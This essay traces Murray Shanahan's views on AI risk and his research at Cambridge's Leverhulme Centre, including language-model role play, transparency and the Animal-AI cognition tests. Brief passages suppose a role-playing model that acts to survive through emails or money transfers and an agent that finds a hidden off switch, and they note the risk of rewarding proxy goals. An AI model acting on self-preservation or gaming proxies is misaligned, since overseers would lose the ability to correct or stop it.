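Shanahan partly answered this by distinguishing cognitive sophistication from brute power. He gave the example of a stupid system that releases self-replicating nanomachines to turn carbon molecules into paperclips, which would not be a superior mind in his sense. The distinction protects his claim about superior minds but does not make such a system less dangerous to people. He also accepted that powerful and destructive AIs might stay at the earlier stages for ever, and that an intelligence explosion might happen before any AI reached the last one. He said he was not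 making empirical predictions, and in the acknowledgements he took the blame for the article's "general air of craziness". The article is evidence that he had been thinking about AI risk for a long time, and that he was more interested in what an AI's mind would be like than in how powerful it would be. It is not a good reason to feel reassured about AI risk.

### Opposing fear

On 20 October 2016, Shanahan spoke at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, against the motion "This House Fears the Rise of Artificial Intelligence". He had been one of the first to sign the open letter, but the two positions are consistent, because the letter expresses high hopes for AI and calls for research, which people can support as a precaution without fearing AI.

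A debate also forces somebody who thinks the right level of worry is between the public's and the researchers' to pick one of two sides, and "fears" is a strong word. Shanahan's comments to Mendoza fit with the side he took. He told her he was as excited about building sophisticated AI as he had been as a boy reading Isaac Asimov, and he hoped it would change the world for the better in his children's lifetimes. He also said that the most sophisticated robot "no more has a mind than your toaster does", but that it would be reckless not to consider human-level AI as a possible outcome of current research.

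He also acted on his advice that researchers should start thinking about these things. According to his list of engagements, he co-organised the symposium "Algorithms Among Us" in December 2015 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Later open letters made stronger demands. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, an issue on which the research agenda had taken no position. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) named Tallinn, Price, Hawking, Musk and Russell as signatories with links to the centre. It did not name Shanahan, but more than 1,000 researchers had signed, so the omission does not show whether he did.

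In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seven of the ten people who had served with Shanahan on the Puerto Rico committee are among its first fifty signatories, including Hassabis, Legg and Russell, but Shanahan is not. The full list is much longer, and even his absence from all of it would not show that he disagreed. Nor does his 2015 signature show that he agreed, because the two texts make very different claims.

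### Language models and role play

In 2018, the year after he joined DeepMind, Shanahan told a conference in Dublin that AI "still isn't very smart", according to The Irish Times' *Machines won’t be taking over yet, says leading robotics expert*. He said it lacked a child's common sense, did not understand simple abstract concepts such as a room, and was bad at trying out new ideas. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, would take several conceptual breakthroughs, and that nobody could know when they would come.

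This was a reasonable description of AI in 2018, but it no longer is in 2026. It is harder to say whether he was right about the breakthroughs, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, owe a lot to both new training methods and scale. Most of them also use the transformer, a design that Google researchers had already published in 2017.

Language models don't fit either of his two routes, because nobody copied them from a brain or designed their behaviour from first principles. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can sound very human without necessarily working like a human mind. In a 2023 *Nature* article, "Role Play with Large Language Models", Shanahan and two co-authors proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. People can then say that the character lies or wants something without supposing that the underlying model has human beliefs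 and desires.

This makes the hope behind "Minds Like Ours" seem less justified. A chatbot seems easy to understand for the same reasons that a person does, but a model that convincingly plays a kind character may play a murderer next. The fact that the model is only playing a role offers little reassurance, because if it plays a character who is desperate to survive, and it can send emails or move money, its actions have real consequences.

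Science fiction also matters more here than Shanahan acknowledged in his interview with Mendoza. The stories may be bad forecasts of what engineers will build, but language models learn partly from them, so they have many examples of evil machines to imitate.

Shanahan has experimented with such role play himself. In *Cosmopsychism and the Xeno Sutra* (2025), he published a conversation in which he got OpenAI's o3 model to do "a bit of conscious AI role play" and then to compose a Buddhist scripture. He treats the consciousness as part of the role and doesn't attribute any to the model.

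When Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Murray Shanahan on AI Consciousness*, suggested that people might need to think twice about turning a conscious AI off, Shanahan replied that perhaps "we need to think twice about turning them on". He thought it might be right to hesitate before building anything genuinely able to suffer. He had put the same question to his Cambridge audience ten years before. He added that it seems bad to mistreat even a machine that only appears conscious, much as it would seem bad to torture a doll. In the same conversation he called *Satori Before Singularity* "slightly bonkers".

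### The forecast of 2014

Shanahan told the BBC that human-level AI was not coming within 10 to 20 years. He was right if he meant only the first ten years, to the end of 2024, but some of his colleagues now think he will be proved wrong if he meant to rule it out until the end of 2034.

Demis Hassabis, who served with Shanahan on the Puerto Rico committee, now runs Google DeepMind. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is close to Shanahan's definition of human-level AI. Shane Legg, who was on the intelligence explosion panel with Shanahan, also thinks AGI is close. He, Hassabis and James Manyika used the words "As we near AGI" to introduce the DeepMind Institute, their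 company's new outlet for essays about AGI.

These men lead a company trying to build AGI, so they have reasons to sound confident, but they also know the unreleased systems better than almost anyone. Shanahan's recent remarks have been about consciousness, not dates.

His advice has held up better than the forecast he gave with it. He wanted researchers to start work even though he thought human-level AI was a long way off. If Hassabis is right, anyone who waited until it looked close has two or three years left, nearly twelve years less than those who started when the letter came out.

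## Shanahan's work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Eleven months after the open letter, Shanahan took a job that let him do some of the research the letter had called for. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had given the University of Cambridge £10 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Staff at CSER and at CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, had developed the proposal, according to CSER's announcement of 3 December 2015, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

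The philosopher Huw Price directed CFI from Cambridge, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led a partner group at Oxford, Russell led one at Berkeley and Shanahan led one at Imperial. All three had taken part in the Puerto Rico conference. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* that CFI would build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda". Its core concern would be safe and beneficial AI in the long term, but it would have a broader remit than CSER's work on catastrophic risk and superintelligence, and would also study philosophical problems and nearer-term ones such as autonomous weapons.

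The grant was larger than Musk's gift to FLI, but it had to last ten years and support four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to pay for about ten postdoctoral researchers. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, later counted ten projects.

Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016, the day before Shanahan argued at the Cambridge Union against fearing AI. In *LCFI Launch* (2016), Hawking said that history was mostly the history of stupidity, so it was a welcome change that people were studying the future of intelligence.

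### A translator

In the interview with Mendoza, Shanahan described his own role. The interview is undated, but its web address, given in CSER's *Murray Shanahan on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, contains "5-1-2016". That almost certainly means 5 January 2016, because the American reading, 1 May, was a Sunday.

Shanahan told Mendoza that the social and philosophical questions about AI had begun to take up some of his working time. CFI would let him divide his time more evenly between those questions and his technical work. Because he wrote code himself, he could act as "a translator" between the centre's technical side and its social and philosophical side.

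Shanahan set Imperial the short-term problem of making a machine's decisions open to inspection, and the long-term problem of working out what other kinds of mind there could be and how people should treat them.

### The jaguar-print sofa

Shanahan's example of a decision that needs inspecting came from an image-recognition program that had learned to tell jaguars, leopards and cheetahs apart. It classified a sofa with a jaguar-print cover as a jaguar.

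The program had presumably learned to recognise the spots and not the animal. Its developers could easily have missed this, because the program could have got every answer right if they had tested it on a thousand photographs of big cats and none of furniture. Shanahan was also thinking of programs that help to choose a patient's treatment or decide whom the police should arrest. A doctor who sees only the words "treatment A" can't tell whether the program relied on the patient's symptoms or on a superficial pattern in the data.

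He described two remedies. Engineers can design a system from the start so that its reasoning is easy to question, or they can add tools to an existing system, for example to display the choices it faced. Adding tools is usually more practical when the system already works well, but the display may simplify what happened inside. Alongside the work at Imperial, Adrian Weller led CFI's Trust and Transparency project from Cambridge, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre* (2016).

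### The space of possible minds

The long-term project took its name from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's phrase "the space of possible minds". This space includes the minds of humans, other animals and any extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Shanahan wanted to know what including human-level AI in this space would mean for an AI's rights or legal personhood. He worked on this with Nicky Clayton and Lucy Cheke, Cambridge psychologists who study clever animals such as crows and jays.

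In October 2016 Shanahan published an essay, "Conscious Exotica", in the online magazine *Aeon*. It maps the space of possible minds by how human-like a thing's behaviour is and how capable it is of consciousness. A brick scores zero on both measures, humans score high on both, and other animals fall in between. The "exotica" of the title are things that are conscious but very unlike humans.

The chart is useful because people tend to confuse the two qualities. They readily see a mind in a machine that chats like a person, and could miss one in a machine that behaves in completely unfamiliar ways. But people judge consciousness largely by behaviour, so the less human a being is, the harder it is to say how high on the chart it belongs, and these are also the beings whose rights are most in doubt.

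Consciousness may also be too complicated for one axis. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) suggested that it has several aspects that occur together in humans but could occur separately in an AI. A machine might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer. If so, two machines could be at the same height on the chart even though cruelty could wrong only one of them. Following Wittgenstein, he also questioned whether there must always be a fact about whether something is conscious. If there isn't, people would have to decide how to treat some machines without a discovery to settle the matter.

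### The Animal-AI tests

The most concrete result of this interest in other minds was a set of tests from CFI's Kinds of Intelligence programme, directed by the philosopher Marta Halina. Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science lists Shanahan, Cheke and Matthew Crosby, a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial, among the programme's members.

Shanahan had seen for himself why AI needed different tests. In his lab at Imperial he had run DQN, DeepMind's system for learning Atari games, and watched its gunship in *Space Invaders* flicker about uselessly for hours. DQN eventually became very good, but its high score didn't reveal what Shanahan saw as its lack of any real understanding of the game as a world of objects that move and collide.

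Psychologists who study animals have a similar problem, since a rat may learn a trick without understanding it. They have spent a century designing experiments to tell the difference. The Animal-AI team rebuilt many of these experiments in a simulated arena. The agent is a small sphere that receives the view in front of it as pixels and can turn and move forwards or backwards. Green and yellow balls stand for food.

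One experiment uses a transparent cylinder that is open at both ends, with food inside. It works like this:

1. The agent starts facing the side of the cylinder, so it can see the food.
2. If it heads straight for the food, it hits the transparent wall, and its score keeps falling as time passes.
3. To succeed, it has to turn away from the food and go round to an open end.
4. It then enters the cylinder and touches the food. It passes if it gets there in time with a score above the pass mark.

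The task is trivial for most people, but a simple strategy fails at it. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a basic program that steers towards food-coloured pixels and away from the colours of harmful objects. It failed all 45 of the cylinder tests and similar tests with barriers.

In 2019 the team ran a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They could build any practice arenas they liked from the same objects, but they didn't see the 900 tests, which were three versions each of 300 tasks. When they submitted an agent, they learned only how many tests it had passed. This made it hard to train an agent for the exam. The Animal-AI Olympics website gives the results by type of task, including these:

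| Task | Tests | Passed by the best agent | Average of the top ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food straight ahead | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Choosing the better branch of a Y-shaped maze | 69 | 61 | 76% |
| Food in a cylinder | 9 | 7 | 48% |
| Choosing the larger amount of food | 90 | 45 | 43% |
| Working out where unseen food must be | 27 | 7 | 17% |
| Going round a barrier | 36 | 12 | 12% |
| Food that moves out of sight | 90 | 23 | 9% |
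| Using objects as tools | 90 | 10 | 2% |

The agents could find food they could see, but they mostly failed when they had to remember it, infer where it was or use something to reach it. Some of their middling scores also overstate their ability. The program that chased coloured pixels couldn't count, yet it passed 41% of the tests on amounts of food, almost as many as the top ten averaged. On tests with food resting on or falling from other objects, it did better than the average of the agents that beat it overall. Many of those agents ignored food in the top half of their view, apparently because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. Much as with the jaguar-print sofa, the agents had learned something that was true in training but not in the test.

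The winning entry, by Denys Makoviichuk, learned by trial and error in hand-designed arenas. Makoviichuk gave it a small extra reward for moving upwards, which helped by making it look for ramps. But rewarding a stand-in for the real goal is risky, as the research agenda illustrates with its example of a robot vacuum cleaner.

The organisers had assumed that people would find the tests easy. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby, Shanahan and colleagues checked this by giving 40 of the tasks to 52 children aged six to ten. The children did about as well as 30 of the competition's agents at basic navigation and significantly better at most of the harder tasks, such as detours and hidden food. But the children, like the agents, did badly at the tool-use tasks, so an agent's 2% score on those tasks is poor evidence that it lacks something every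 child has.

### Common sense before language

Shanahan set out the thinking behind the tests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, a 2020 article with Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Cheke that CFI partly funded. The article starts from the sentence "The falling rock smashed the bottle". To understand it, a person has to know what an object is, what it is to move through space, and how one event causes another. Many animals grasp some of this without language. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that this kind of common sense comes before language and that AI systems of the time lacked it. They proposed that AI agents should acquire it by acting in rich simulated worlds, after which researchers might be able to tackle language.

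They also argued that success at a task an agent has trained on shows very little. They cited an experiment in which rooks had to use a stick to move food out of a transparent tube, and the food fell into a trap if they moved it the wrong way. A bird could learn the right direction by trial and error, so the experimenters then rearranged the tube. Some rooks solved the new versions within a few tries, which the experimenters took as evidence that these birds understood how the trap worked. Shanahan and his colleagues wanted to test AI agents on unfamiliar versions of tasks in the same way.

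The advice about testing has held up better than the proposed order of work. Companies tackled language first, with enormous success. Shanahan and colleagues had written that for systems trained on text alone, a lack of contact with the world was arguably an "insuperable barrier" to fully matching human common sense. The leading models now learn from images as well, so their progress doesn't directly test that claim, but it does show that an AI can become extremely useful with language without first learning from the world as an animal does.

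In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 40 tasks that the children had done. The models passed some of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hard ones, and the children did better throughout. However, the models had clumsier controls. They saw only one picture after each set of commands, so a model that turned all the way around could miss food it had passed on the way, and they could issue only 30 sets of commands in each test. Newer models have long since overtaken all three, so these scores don't reflect what current models can do.

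Dreamer-v3, a newer kind of game-playing agent that had achieved record results in *Minecraft*, did not do especially well either. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) trained it on one version of every task. It would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, two places above a hand-written program, despite its advantage over the original entrants, who had never seen the tasks.

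The best recent evidence comes from different tests, those in *CogGym* (2026), which compares 50 language models with people on 258 published experiments about common sense. It uses R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's answers account for. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments in text and 0.43 on those with video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave 0.93 and 0.92. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but the improvement was much slower than in mathematics and coding.

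This supports Shanahan's view that common sense is a separate problem from formal reasoning. However, R² measures how closely a model's answers match people's, including their mistakes, so it is not quite a measure of the model's common sense. A model that judged falling blocks more accurately than people would have a lower R² as a result.

### How far the work carried out the letter's agenda

The work on transparency closely fits the research agenda. If people can see that a program relies on spots, they can correct the program before it does harm, which helps with both validity and control.

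The Animal-AI tests help less directly. Safety depends partly on knowing what a system can't do. If a driverless car doesn't track objects that are out of sight, it might behave as if the road were clear when a child walks behind a parked van. Its makers would want to discover this in a simulator rather than on the road. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz argue in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that methods from animal research can keep people from overstating or understating what AI can do. The programme also led to more work on measurement, including RECOG-AI, an AI evaluation project that the American defence research agency DARPA funded from 2021 to 2023.

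But measuring an ability doesn't make a system safe. An agent that passed every hidden-food test would be better at finding both food and a hidden off switch. The tests don't address the agent's goals, and the research agenda's hardest problems were about goals.

The Animal-AI tests could even work against the letter's purpose, because a hard test gives engineers who want more capable AI a target. Crosby and colleagues hoped that solving their tests would be a milestone "on the path towards general intelligence". In practice the tests probably did little to speed up AI, since the big advances came from language models. Animal-AI is best described as good research on intelligence that is also useful for safety.

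### CFI and Shanahan's role in 2026

CFI is now one of several Cambridge centres under the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, is its executive director and Stephen Cave is its academic director, according to the institute's page *Dr Rachel Adams*. Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, one of CFI's original partners, in 2024.

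The ten-year grant is at or near its end. The centre opened in October 2016, but Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected most research posts to start in April 2017, so the money may last into 2027. He had hoped to add longer-term funding. Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025) reports that the Leverhulme Trust awarded another £10 million over ten years for research on AI and society in 2025, this time to a centre at Durham. This award doesn't rule out further money for Cambridge.

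The Leverhulme Centre's undated programme page, *Kinds of intelligence*, still lists Shanahan as "Spoke Co-Lead, Imperial". His part in the research seems to have shrunk. He co-authored the competition paper, the 2020 article and the study with children, but not the 2024 tests on language models or the 2025 update. By then he worked mainly at DeepMind, which the programme names as an industry partner.
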